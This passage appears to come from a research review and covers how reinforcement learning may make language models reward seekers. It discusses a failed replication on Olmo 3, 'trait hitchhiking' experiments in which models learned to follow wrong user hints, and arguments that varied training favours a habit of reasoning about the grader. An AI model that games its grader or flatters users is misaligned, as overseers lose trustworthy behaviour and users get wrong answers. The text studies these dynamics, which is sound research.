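Højmark and colleagues studied only one production training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or may not be capable enough to think about its grader. The fake documents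 may also have worked less well on a new model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the method to work.

### Which traits training favours

If training is responsible for behaviour like this, it would help to know which traits a given kind of training will make more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. It applies to any trait that people can recognize from a model's answers alone, such as flattery:

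ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and ΔT is the change in the average amount of the trait. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If a training step makes each of those answers 20% more likely and each of the others 20% less likely, the covariance is 0.1, and the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 50% to 60%.

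The equation doesn't include the reason those answers became more likely. The grader might have rewarded agreement, or correct answers that happened to agree with the user. Soubki and colleagues call the second case hitchhiking. They tested it by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time.

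Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. All the models started out the same, practised on the same problems and received rewards by the same rule. Only the accuracy of the hints differed, so this is unusually clear evidence that a trait came from the training and not from the model's level of ability. It also shows that developers can produce a trait without rewarding it. That makes the condition "unless trained otherwise" harder to apply, because perhaps nobody intended the training that made the difference.

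Soon afterwards, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the different pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that people can test arguments about what training will do. The researchers checked it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

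An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests why. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds divided equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets at most 100 rounds of practice, while the habit of thinking about the grader can get 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets at most 10 rounds, and the habit can still get 1,000. In the toy model, even a habit that is very rare at the start can overtake the tricks if the training is varied enough.

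Capability still matters, because training can't strengthen a habit that never occurs. In one of Soubki and colleagues' simulations, a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, however closely it would have matched the reward. Similarly, a model can't learn to please a grader until it can form the idea of one. A more capable model may come up with that idea more often from the start, and would then need less varied training before the habit of pleasing the grader took over.
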